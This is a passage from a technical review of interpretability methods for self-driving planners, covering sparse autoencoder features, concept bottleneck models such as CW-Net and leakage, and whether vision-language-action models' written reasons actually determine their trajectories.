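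The thresholds are high because the planner is noisy. Reordering the list of objects can change its planned speed, and 99% of these changes are smaller than the threshold of 2.0 metres per second. An object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second therefore counts as irrelevant, so some of the apparent false alarms may be objects with a real but modest influence. Earlier studies found attention more accurate, but they compared it with objects that people labelled as dangerous, or checked whether a rule-based driver could avoid collisions using only the most attended object. Agreement with human labels makes a map plausible, but only the deletion test measures which objects influenced PlanT's planned speed.

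Heat maps can also be used to estimate a plan's risk automatically, without a person inspecting them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, studied three planners that use six cameras. For each trajectory, they searched for image regions that nearly reproduced it on their own and changed it a lot when removed. They then measured how concentrated those regions were, on the theory that a planner relying on one small area is fragile. Given one plan that would hit something and one that would not, their measure gave the colliding plan the higher risk score 77% of the time, compared with 55–64% for measures based on the number and position of objects in the scene.

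That helps engineers choose which recordings to examine, but it would make a poor alarm. At this level of accuracy, a threshold that catches 70% of collisions would also flag roughly 30% of safe plans. If one plan in 200 leads to a collision, about 99 in 100 warnings would be false. The search also has to run the planner many times for each map.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A heat map doesn't show what the network recognised in a highlighted region. Sparse autoencoders are intended to show this by separating the features that share the network's neurons.

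Gagvani and colleagues begin by running their driving model on 415,663 recorded frames and saving the planner's internal state each time. The state is a list of 384 numbers, *x*, taken just before the planner proposes trajectories. After some rescaling, the autoencoder turns it into a list of feature strengths, *z*, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers:

$$z=\text{ReLU}\left(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x,\;k)\right)\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

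The first matrix, labelled "enc" for encoder, gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second matrix, the decoder, holds one direction for each feature and adds those directions in proportion to the remaining scores. Training adjusts both matrices to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals. Gagvani and colleagues use 384 features and allow 24 to be active at once. Because so few can be active for each scene, the autoencoder rebuilds the numbers best if each feature captures a pattern that recurs across many scenes.

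Suppose two neurons represent a red light as (1, 0), a cyclist as (−0.5, 0.87) and roadworks as (−0.5, −0.87), and an autoencoder has learned those three directions. If the recorded values are −0.5 and 0.87, the encoder scores the red light at −0.5, the cyclist at 1 and the roadworks at −0.5. When *k* is 1, the autoencoder keeps only the highest score, which is the cyclist's. The decoder multiplies the cyclist direction by 1 and recovers the recorded values. The engineer now sees one active feature instead of two ambiguous numbers. But if a red light and a cyclist appear together, keeping one feature means losing the other, so *k* must not be too small.

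The autoencoder does not name the features, so engineers look at the scenes in which a feature is most active and guess what they have in common. To test the guess, they change the feature's strength, decode the altered list and run the rest of the model on the result. Researchers call this feature steering. If raising a supposed "red light" feature does not make the car brake, either the label is wrong or the planner makes little use of the feature.

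*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on language models, notes that the list of features is not guaranteed to be complete. If the planner represents more than 384 features, an autoencoder with only 384 must miss or merge some of them. Motzkus and Bernhard also consider it generally infeasible to assign a clear meaning to every feature.

### Features in a planner

Gagvani and colleagues looked for features that tended to be active in the same scenes and found four main groups. One was most active when the car was driving straight slowly or standing still, another when it was driving straight fast, and the other two in left and right turns. They could recover the route intent (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy using only the most active group.

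The result is less impressive than it sounds because route intent was one of the model's inputs, so an engineer could have read the command directly. Route intent and the car's past motion both went directly into the internal state that the autoencoder analysed, and the past motion explains the slow and fast groups. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which together imply that 78–89% of the scenes were straight. Always answering "straight" would have scored about as high. The experiment is still a useful check that the method can find information known to be there.

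In the same team's variance analysis, the image contributed to only about a third of the variation in the features. The route command and past motion, separately or together, accounted for the rest. An explanation based on the most active features could therefore mostly restate the route command and the car's current speed.

Researchers used an image-editing model to alter 615 scenes, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and kept the other inputs fixed to find features that respond to the road. In one scene, changing the light to red strongly changed a few features and changed the plan from driving on to stopping. This works as a counterfactual test only if the edit changes nothing else. In one failed edit, the software added an oddly placed stop sign and deleted some parked cars. In another, a clearly visible new stop sign barely shortened the planned path.

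If a feature represents a reason to stop, adding a stop sign should activate it, and raising its value by hand should make the car brake. The two effects agreed in direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between them was 0.172, so one effect accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Some features worked much better. For example, raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was most active. But feature 137 was the strongest braking feature out of 340, so this result is weak evidence about typical features.

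Labelling features by the scenes that activate them is risky for the same reason. Features that accompanied sideways movement in ordinary driving usually produced it when the researchers raised their activation, with a correlation of 0.69 across features. The correlation was 0.43 for braking and −0.29 for path curvature, so a feature associated with sharp curves was, if anything, more likely to straighten the path. The researchers attribute this to curvature being numerically sensitive, but it is still a reason to test a label before trusting it.

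The last experiment tested whether the autoencoder's features could improve the planner, which proposes 50 trajectories and picks the one it scores best. A small added network used these features to correct the scores, reducing the average error of the chosen trajectory by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres from an original 1.40 metres. The same network reduced the error by 2.74% with the planner's raw internal numbers and by 2.86% with an encoder trained from scratch for the task. Most of the gain therefore came from adding a correction at all, and the sparse features contributed about a centimetre. None of these experiments let the car drive in closed loop, so they do not show how errors or interventions would build up.

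### Removing harmful features

Motzkus and Bernhard connect features to the reasons a planner prefers one trajectory to another. Their main example is GTRS, which chooses from a fixed set of trajectories. It has a separate output for each part of a trajectory's score, such as avoiding collisions, making progress and obeying traffic lights. Just before these outputs, they inserted an autoencoder with 256 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They then replaced each feature's strength with its average to see which outputs changed.

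A feature can be active without raising the score of the chosen trajectory. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active because a left turn was possible, but it lowered the score for driving straight on. Listing "left-turn markings" among the reasons for going straight would therefore have been wrong.

The most worrying link was between a feature for a car close ahead and the traffic-light score. Cars often stop behind other cars at red lights, so the model has apparently learned to use a nearby car as a cue for the light. This closely resembles the behavior of a planner that brakes for brake lights instead of a pedestrian. The model scored 0.999 out of 1 for traffic lights on NAVSIM, so the link may be harmless, or the benchmark may contain too few red lights without a car in front to expose it. Engineers can now test the model directly on red lights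 with no car in front.

Motzkus and Bernhard also identified a feature that had a negative influence on several outputs, along with two others closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero and ran GTRS on NAVSIM's evaluation scenes again, using an extended version of the NAVSIM score:

| Part of the score | With autoencoder | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
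| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time gap | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Stays on drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Removing the features also improved on the original model, which had no autoencoder and scored 0.524, and it required no retraining. However, progress fell by about a sixth. The altered model tends to replace risky, fast trajectories with moderate ones that stay in the lane. That may well be a better way to drive, but it is unclear whether removing the features corrected a specific mistake or just made the car more cautious.

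It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing these particular features. The autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the model's internal numbers, yet inserting it lowered the score from 0.524 to about 0.50, so the missing 0.5% affected the score. Other autoencoders of the same type gave scores between 0.418 and 0.552 with no features removed, and the best of them, with 1,024 features, beat the original model. An improvement of 0.096 is large, but a comparison with removing three features at random would make it much more convincing.

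Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their effects on the score and do not say what the features represent, so an engineer could use this repair without understanding it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a study of language models, describes a gap between how interpretable features are and how useful they are for steering a model. The same gap seems to exist in driving, where changing an unlabelled feature can improve the score and raising one with a sensible label may do little.

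### Larger models and better labels

Human guesses about what a feature means are slow to make and hard to compare. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a fixed set of labels. It studies driving world models, which predict how the scene will develop as well as what the car should do. For 300 camera images, software recorded where the vehicles, roads and traffic lights were and how they related to each other, such as which cars shared a lane. The researchers then checked whether any single feature was active in the matching part of the image.

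Tao and colleagues measured the match between features and objects with F1, which is 1 when a feature covers the whole object and nothing else. Ordinary sparse autoencoders averaged 0.24. Their own method, which groups up to four directions into one feature and links neighbouring parts of the image, averaged 0.35, but an existing type of autoencoder reached 0.34. The new method scored highest on roads, at 0.67, so its average for cars, large vehicles and traffic lights was only about 0.24. The software that generated the reference labels also makes mistakes, but with scores this low it would be misleading to call a typical feature "the car feature".

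The researchers also used features to prevent two simulated collisions. In one scene, they strengthened a feature that responded to the backs of cars, and the model slowed down and avoided a truck. In the other, they removed a feature associated with open road, which had a similar effect. Both results fit the features' labels. But the first change was more than ten times as large as the activity it modified, and the second was two and a half times as large, far outside the model's normal operation. The researchers also picked both scenes and searched for interventions that worked in them, and each test covered a single four-second plan. The tests show that these features can affect driving, but not that the model normally uses them to avoid trucks.

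### Who can use the results

Engineers can already use these methods, mainly to decide what to test next. Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera from a second model, iPad, left the model's features unchanged, and that the camera had no measurable influence on its output. A developer who knows this can remove the camera or change the training so that the model has to use it. Passengers would not have noticed the problem, and it might not have shown up in a test score. Engineers can also use the link between a car ahead and the traffic-light score to decide which scenes to collect.

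This work requires access to the model's weights and internal activity, which people outside a company rarely have. Published research can also be hard to check. As of 17 November 2026, Tao and colleagues could confirm that code and trained autoencoders were publicly available for Gagvani and colleagues' study but not for Motzkus and Bernhard's, so other teams may have to rebuild the three-feature experiment from its description.

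Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering*, suggest showing engineers a heat map for each layer and giving consumers something simpler. Knowing that feature 137 was active is of little use to a passenger. A bright patch over a pedestrian is easier to follow, but the passenger cannot tell whether the map is faithful or would look the same if the network's weights were random. Describing the features in sentences would help only if the features were labeled correctly. Gomes and colleagues imagine a faulty car that stops whenever it rains, whose explanation system has learned to blame a red light because users prefer that answer. An engineer could expose the fault by running the model on a dry version of the same scene, but a passenger could not run that test.

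## Making the planner decide through named concepts

Engineers use heat maps and sparse autoencoders to look for the reasons behind a trained network's decisions. They can instead build readable categories into the model, such as "pedestrian at the kerb" or "close to cyclist", and display them while the car drives. The display explains the driving only if the planner uses those categories and receives no other information about the road. Many models don't meet this condition, including some that their developers describe as interpretable.

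### Readable outputs that the planner can ignore

Besides a trajectory, end-to-end models such as VAD may output boxes around other road users, a map of the lanes, or an occupancy map, which marks the space that other road users take up now and in the next few seconds. When VAD was given blank images, it lost its detections, but its trajectories barely changed. In other designs, these outputs have no connection to the trajectory at all.

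*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) presents an NVIDIA model that turns camera images into a grid of numbers describing the road from above. Four modules then use the grid in parallel. One draws the map, one tracks road users and predicts their motion, one predicts occupancy, and one plans. The planner takes no input from the other three, so an engineer can switch them off while the car drives without changing the planned trajectories. With them off, PARA-Drive runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, an earlier model that connects its modules in sequence.

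The other modules still matter during training. When the researchers trained a similar model without occupancy prediction, its average error rose from 0.57 to 0.82 metres and its off-road rate from 0.32% to 4.19%. Learning to predict occupancy improves the grid that the planner uses, even though the predicted occupancy maps don't affect the trajectories it produces.

In the reverse experiment, Weng and colleagues took the grid away from the planner and made it rely on one other module. In some runs they gave the planner that module's readable output, and in others the internal numbers from which the module computes it.

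| What the planner received besides the route command | Average error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| The grid and the motion module's internal numbers | 0.53 m | 0.13% |
| Nothing | 4.66 m | 5.88% |
| Boxes around road users | 1.10 m | 0.97% |
| Internal numbers behind the boxes | 0.54 m | 0.14% |
| The drawn map | 1.59 m | 1.22% |
| Internal numbers behind the map | 0.58 m | 0.20% |

A planner given only the readable boxes made twice the error of one given the numbers behind them, so the boxes left out much of what it needed. More surprisingly, a planner given only the map module's internal numbers collided almost as rarely as the full version, even though that module's job is to draw road edges, lanes and crossings, which do not show where other cars are. Those numbers probably also encoded the car's speed or information about surrounding traffic, in which case calling them "the map" would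 be inaccurate. These are open-loop results on nuScenes, so the gaps could be quite different in closed loop.

*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) takes the PARA-Drive findings as a reason to remove modules and save computing power. Weng and colleagues suggest running the modules only when someone needs a display or a safety check. Both approaches make sense for speed, but in PARA-Drive the car never brakes because of the pedestrian outline on the screen, though a passenger who sees it will assume that it does.

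### Concept bottlenecks

The obvious remedy is to make the readable categories the planner's only input. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this design its name. One part of the network, *g*, turns the input *x* into a short list of concept values, and a second part, *f*, sees only that list:

$$\hat{c} = g(x) \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

One concept-based model graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A radiologist who thinks a "bone spur" is a blemish on the film can set that concept's value to zero and see what grade the model then gives. This would not work with a model that predicts the concepts and the grade separately from the image, because editing a concept would not affect the grade.

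For a car, this makes the counterfactual test very easy, because it requires changing only a concept's value, not editing an image. Suppose a planner computes a stopping score by adding 2 times its value for "pedestrian at the kerb" to 0.5 times its value for "car ahead braking", and stops if the total is above 1. At the crossing the values are 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is 2.2 and the car stops. With the pedestrian value set to zero, the score falls to 0.4 and the car drives on. With only the braking value set to zero, the score is 1.8 and the car still stops. The decision to stop therefore depended on the pedestrian value.

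However, the test changes the model's value for "pedestrian", not the actual pedestrian. If that value really responds to the painted stripes instead, the result will look the same. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that interventions mean little when a model predicts its concepts inaccurately.

The bottleneck cost them little accuracy. On the X-rays, the typical error was 0.418 grades with a bottleneck and 0.441 without. In a second task, naming one of 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. That model learned both parts together, by minimising

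$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept},\,j}$$

where λ sets how much the concepts count compared with the final answer. When the researchers trained the two parts separately, the error rose to 24.0%. Joint training helps because it lets the model adjust its version of a concept to suit the task, which is convenient for accuracy and less so for anyone who takes the concept's name literally.

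### How CW-Net works

*Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used concept bottlenecks to predict driving commands. The best-known driving example is now the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional put in a real car and published in *Nature* in September 2026.

They began with a planner that had learned from human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which means that it learned a scoring rule under which the human drivers' choices come out well. For each candidate trajectory, the network computes a list of internal numbers, *z*. The last layer, *R*, turns these into a score called the reward, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest one. CW-Net replaces that last layer with two new parts:

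$$\text{before: } R(z) \qquad\qquad \text{after: } R'(C(z))$$

*C* is a concept classifier, which turns *z* into values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". *R′* is a new reward layer that takes only those values as input. The team trained the two together and kept everything before *z* frozen. The target for *C* was the scenario type labelled in recorded scenes, and the target for *R′* was the driving decision. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports 130 million training examples, each with several labelled concepts.

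Because the network is frozen, *C* can extract only information that *z* already contains. If the planner has learned nothing about cyclists, training *C* on cyclist labels will not make it detect them reliably. This would be a defect in a perception module, but it is useful here because a cyclist score that stays low in front of an obvious cyclist suggests that the planner is missing something.

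Replacing the last layer did little harm to the driving. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), one of the study's senior authors reports a difference of less than 1% from leading driving algorithms. He also claims that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". In this respect, CW-Net goes further than the feature analysis by Motzkus and Bernhard, which connected concepts to trajectory scores in a finished model that could still use other information.

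### Three tests in a real car

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. They used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so some of its behavior needed explaining. MIT AeroAstro says the road tests took place on a private track, while Tomov also mentions data collection on public roads around Las Vegas. In three situations, the driver misunderstood what the planner was doing and corrected the misunderstanding after seeing the concepts on a display.

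The first involved stops near parked vehicles, where the driver had misjudged the planner's reason for stopping until the display corrected the mistake.

In the second, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed it, which is good evidence that the cone was not needed for the stop. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle, and Tomov describes the planner as hallucinating one because of its past training data. The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from the display. Setting that concept to zero and checking whether the planner then drives on would test it directly.

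In the third case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist, but according to CW-Net it had not. Both published accounts say that the planner had chosen a trajectory that ignored the cyclist and that a separate emergency system braked when the car got too close. They differ slightly on detection. Tomov writes that the vehicle as a whole detected the cyclist properly, while MIT AeroAstro says that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". After seeing the display, the driver became more careful around the cyclist, and follow-up analysis confirmed that the emergency system had stopped the car.

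This is the most convincing of the three tests because the confirmation did not depend on the display. It also matters most for safety, since the driver could not have told from the clean stops that the car was relying on its last safety system. But the test contradicts Tomov's claim if "the car" means the whole vehicle, because the vehicle braked without any concept in CW-Net triggering it. The claim can hold only for the planner's choices, and backup systems outside the planner need their own explanations.

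One of the tests also used a variant of the architecture, so the results do not all apply to the same network. The situations were chosen because the driver was wrong about them, so they show that CW-Net can correct a mistaken belief but not how often it would mislead a driver who was right.

### Information hidden in the concept values

Kenny calls CW-Net "causally faithful" because the reward layer receives only the concept values as input. The layer does rely on those values, but not necessarily on the concepts they are named after, because a value between 0 and 1 can encode much more than whether a cyclist is nearby.

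Suppose the display gives "close to cyclist" a value of 2% for one candidate trajectory and 4% for another. A driver would read both as "no cyclist". If the reward layer multiplies the value by −50, though, the two scores differ by a full point, which may be enough to decide where the car goes. The difference could come from a lorry, a wet road or anything else that nudges the classifier. Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the definition for leakage about the task:

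$$I(\hat{C}_i;\,Y) > I(C_i;\,Y)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The left side is how much information the model's version of a concept contains about the right answer *Y*, and the right side is how much the true label contains. If the left side is larger, the model has put extra information about *Y* into the concept.

Leakage can be large even when the concepts are useless for the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to give handwritten digits two values, "is 4" and "is 5", using images that included no fours or fives. The correct label for both was always "no", so using the labels to tell odd digits from even ones could work no better than a coin toss. A second network given the first network's values got 69% right, because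 the values depend on how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5, which varies by digit. The first network had learned its concepts before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so training the parts separately does not prevent leakage.

An incomplete list of concepts makes this problem worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer depended on three independent facts, but the bottleneck had room for only two. A network given the true labels for those two scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999 because it had encoded the third fact in the values for the other two. It also made one of the named concepts look more important than it was, which would be a serious problem for a dashboard that ranks the reasons for braking.

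Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace all this to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing everything about its concept but never penalises it for containing other things. In the worst case, a unit labelled "cyclist" could encode the entire image. They add a penalty that pushes each unit towards a value predictable from its concept label alone. Another option is to round every value to yes or no, which removes the difference between 2% and 4%. Rounding helps a lot, although Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information about the input.

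CW-Net has most of the risk factors. It trains the classifier and reward layer together, uses graded values, and is unlikely to have a complete list of concepts. If no concept covers a ball in the road, the planner can react to the ball only if it changes the values of other concepts, and the display will then show those concepts as the reason for the reaction.

That makes the driving result hard to interpret. A loss of less than 1% could mean that the named concepts cover nearly everything that matters on the benchmark, or that the planner received the rest through leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect a model's performance. A planner that drove noticeably worse in scenes its concepts did not cover might be better evidence of a real bottleneck.

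### Testing for leakage

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether a model relies on the meaning of its concept labels. The test shuffles the labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a frog may carry the labels of a lorry, and retrains the model. A model that relies on the labels' meaning should then do no better than chance. On two standard sets of small photographs, a model with yes-or-no concepts stayed at or near chance. A different design, which reads graded concept values, remained almost as accurate as it was with the true labels, so its accuracy evidently depended very little on what the concept names meant.

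Engineers could run the same test on CW-Net by shuffling the scenario labels, so that "close to cyclist" was attached to random scenes, and retraining *C* and *R′*. If the car still drove within 1% of the original, the names would not be constraining the planner. If it drove far worse, the claim of faithfulness would have much stronger support than the architecture alone provides.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers worry too much about leakage. Nobody can list every relevant concept in advance, so a model with no leakage will be less accurate whenever the list is incomplete, and its concepts will not fully explain the task. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will either misclassify reptiles or pick up scales some other way. He would accept "benign" leakage as long as the model passes an intervention test, meaning that its answers improve when someone supplies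 the correct concept values. He proposes training models for this directly by also minimising their error when all the concepts have been corrected.

For driving, he seems right about accuracy, but accepting leakage limits what we can infer from the display. An intervention test can usefully show that raising "close to cyclist" makes the planner slow down, but not that the planner slowed down for a cyclist this time, since the same value may have risen for another reason. Drivers also should not take the displayed percentages literally. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that once a value carries other information, it no longer gives the probability that the concept is present.

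### Right action, wrong concept

A concept can also come to represent the entirely wrong thing. This happens most easily when a model learns its concepts from the final answers, with few or no labels for the concepts themselves. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, call this a reasoning shortcut and illustrate it with sums of handwritten digits. If every training example is either 0 + 6 = 6 or 2 + 8 = 10, a model can read the first pair as 3 and 3 and the second as 5 and 5, and get every sum right while misreading every digit.

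The driving version uses BDD-OIA, a dataset in which a model must decide which actions are safe, using rules such as "a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle means stop". *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports that models can confuse pedestrians with red lights, because both call for stopping in every training example. The car then stops correctly but gives a false reason for stopping. The benchmark also includes an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If the ambulance confuses pedestrians with red lights, its rules would allow it to drive at them in an emergency.

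Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that a few labelled examples can prevent much of this if the model has to keep each concept close to its examples. With one example per concept, their method raised concept accuracy on a digit task from 4% to 96%, measured by a score that weights all concepts equally. It also improved the driving concepts. CW-Net should be less prone to reasoning shortcuts than models trained only on actions, because it learns from many labelled scenes.

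Its concepts are still often wrong. In the study's preprint, mean precision was 23%, meaning that when the classifier reported a concept as present, the label agreed less than a quarter of the time on average. Such figures make the classifier look worse than it is when concepts are rare. Suppose a concept applies to 100 scenes in 10,000, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 3% of the others. It is right about 97% of the scenes, yet it raises 297 false alarms alongside 90 correct reports, a precision of 23%. A safety driver still experiences those false alarms. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the published study's supplementary results also show classification errors.

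An explanation can have low precision and still be faithful. The label "approaching stopped vehicle" was wrong about the road beside the traffic cone, but it was useful because it appeared to show the planner's mistake. The frozen network may represent a vehicle that is not there, in which case a false label tells the driver what the planner got wrong. But the network may also represent something else that the classifier has mislabelled, and then the label gives the driver a new false belief. The display looks the same in both cases, so someone has to change the scene or the concept value to find out which it is.

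### What people came to believe

The road tests involved very few people, so the team also ran experiments online. In the preprint's study of 120 participants, average agreement with the wrong belief about the car was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The lower average still suggests that some participants partly agreed with the wrong belief. MIT AeroAstro describes online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas, in which explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

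How well people can predict the car's behaviour is a better measure of an explanation than how much they like it. A person who learns that the planner is ignoring cyclists can predict trouble with the next one, which is roughly what the safety driver did. However, a confident label will shift people's beliefs whether or not it is correct. Researchers could separate the effect of a faithful explanation from the effect of any explanation by showing some participants concepts from a randomly chosen scene. Because precision can be as low as 23%, it would also help to test whether wrong labels in ordinary scenes make people abandon correct first guesses.

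These results do not show that CW-Net prevents crashes. The experiments measured what people believed and predicted, not whether a safety driver could notice the display, work out what it means and brake in time. According to The Rundown AI, the team's project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. At 30 km/h a car covers more than 8 metres per second, so a driver who takes two seconds to read the percentages travels most of the 18 metres to the crossing. For now, the display is better suited to supervised tests, where an engineer can stop the car and run the scene again.

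## Written reasons from driving models, and whether the car follows them

Drivers needed time to interpret the percentages on CW-Net's display, whereas almost anyone can understand "stopping for the pedestrian". A sentence can also mention things that nobody put on a list of concepts, such as a ball in the road. But a driving model can learn to write good sentences without using them to drive.

### From human captions to VLA models

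Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built the BDD-X dataset from 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, totaling about 77 hours. They asked online workers to watch the videos as if they were driving instructors. The workers wrote what the driver did, such as moving into the left lane, and separately wrote why, such as a school bus stopping ahead. They explained more than 26,000 actions.

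Kim and colleagues trained one network to drive, froze it, and trained a second network to write explanations. They wanted introspective explanations, which draw on the driving network's internal state, rather than rationalizations, which justify its behaviour afterwards, so they trained the second network to attend to the same parts of the image as the first. In one scene, the driving network attended to the car in front, and the second network gave that car's slow speed as the reason for the driving behaviour. A version without the shared attention did not mention the car and produced the explanation "because it's turning to the right".

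Human judges rated 66.0% of the explanations from the better of two aligned versions as correct, compared with 64.0% of the rationalizations, a difference of five clips out of 250. The other aligned version scored 62.4%. These ratings only measure plausibility. The workers who wrote the labels were also guessing why a stranger had braked or turned, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels rationalizations too. Nobody can write down the true reason a network braked and use it as training data. In this design, the model also produced the text after the driving commands, so the text could not affect the car.

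VLA models such as Alpamayo instead write their reasons first. *Alpamayo-R1* criticizes many earlier datasets for offering vague advice to be careful, citing irrelevant details such as sunny weather, or naming causes that appeared only later in the video. Its own labels, called the Chain of Causation, follow a fixed procedure. An annotator starts about half a second before the driver reacts and lists the relevant things visible in the previous two seconds. The annotator watches the next six seconds only after making this list, then chooses at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a closed set and writes a sentence connecting the decisions to their causes. People write or check about a tenth of the labels, and language models such as GPT-5 generate the rest.

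Each label names a definite decision, so software can compare it with the trajectory. But the label is still an observer's account of why a human driver acted. The model learns to write what such an observer would write and to drive as the human drove, and it could learn the two skills separately.

### How the text can reach the trajectory

In Alpamayo, a vision-language model writes the reasons one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each layer of this model stores numbers for every token it processes, including the tokens that represent the images. A second network, the action expert, generates the trajectory. Each layer of the action expert reads the numbers stored by the matching layer of the vision-language model (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*). The written reasons can affect the car only through these stored numbers, which the expert receives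 along with those for the images and past motion.

The expert begins with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 future moments, then corrects them in ten steps:

$$a_{t+0.1} = a_t + 0.1\,v(a_t,\,o,\,r)$$

Here *a* is the list of values, *t* runs from 0 to 1 over the ten steps, *o* is what the car has observed, *r* is the written reasons and *v* is the correction the expert computes. Suppose one moment's random starting value is an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, and the expert outputs a correction of −3 at every step. After ten steps the value is −2, and the car brakes. The written reasons affect the driving only if *v* changes when *r* changes. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the expert could learn to compute *v* from the observations alone.

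Training gives the expert some incentive to use the text, because whoever wrote it had already seen the next six seconds. For example, "nudge left" reveals which side the human driver chose when both were open. In routine scenes, though, the images and the car's motion may already determine the trajectory, leaving the text little to add.

Other VLA models connect the text to the trajectory differently. AutoVLA generates its trajectory as further tokens directly after the text. ORION generates answers to a series of questions about the scene, then passes a list of numbers, not the text, to a separate planner.

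Training with reasons seems to improve driving. On difficult scenes, a small version of Alpamayo-R1 had a best-of-six error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for the same model trained on trajectories alone. But the gain could come from training on the reasons rather than from reading them while driving. Similarly, learning to predict occupancy improved PARA-Drive's planner even though the planner never received the occupancy maps. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers, suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as an aid during training.

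The pruning experiments by Kim, Son and colleagues also suggest that a model can lose much of its ability to answer questions about driving scenes and still largely keep its ability to drive. The researchers estimated how much each part of a later model, Alpamayo-1.5, mattered for its text and for its trajectories. The two rankings largely agreed in the first 22 of the vision-language model's 36 layers and then diverged. The researchers then removed about 40% of the units in every layer, keeping those most important for the trajectory. The best-of-six error rose from 0.84 to 1.01 metres and the closed-loop score on their main set of scenes did not fall, but accuracy on questions about driving scenes fell from 73.2% to 37.0%, no better than always answering "yes".

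When the researchers instead kept the units most important for the text, the model could still reproduce the original reasons fairly well but answered only 30.2% of the questions correctly. Apparently it could still write reasons after losing much of its ability to interpret the scene. However, pruning damages the model, and the skills are not independent. When the researchers removed half the units, keeping those most important for the trajectory, both driving and answers collapsed.

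### Two requirements

Written reasons explain a car's behaviour only if the trajectory depends on the content of the text and the text tracks the things in the scene that cause the car to act. A model could meet either requirement without the other. If it writes "slowing for the pedestrian" on an empty road and slows because of that sentence, it meets only the first. If the text correctly names a real pedestrian but the planner slows for that pedestrian without using the text, the model meets only the second.

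Researchers can test whether the driving depends on the written reasons by editing the text while keeping the images the same. To test whether the reasons track what causes the driving, they can edit the images and let the model write new reasons and plan a new trajectory. Tang and colleagues add that the edited text or scene must remain realistic, and that the tester should look for the right kind of change. For example, replacing "proceed" with "yield" should affect whether the car yields, but it need not put the car at any particular point on the road. Editing irrelevant words should not change the driving.

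### Planning without the reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) studied dependence by training versions of the same vision-language model with and without written reasons, camera images, and a text input giving the car's motion, past path and navigation goal. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons for each human driver's trajectory in about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. The table shows driving scores over three seconds, where higher is better.

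| What the model used | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route text, written reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, motion and route text | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route text only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasons, no motion or route text | 54.56 | 79.19 |

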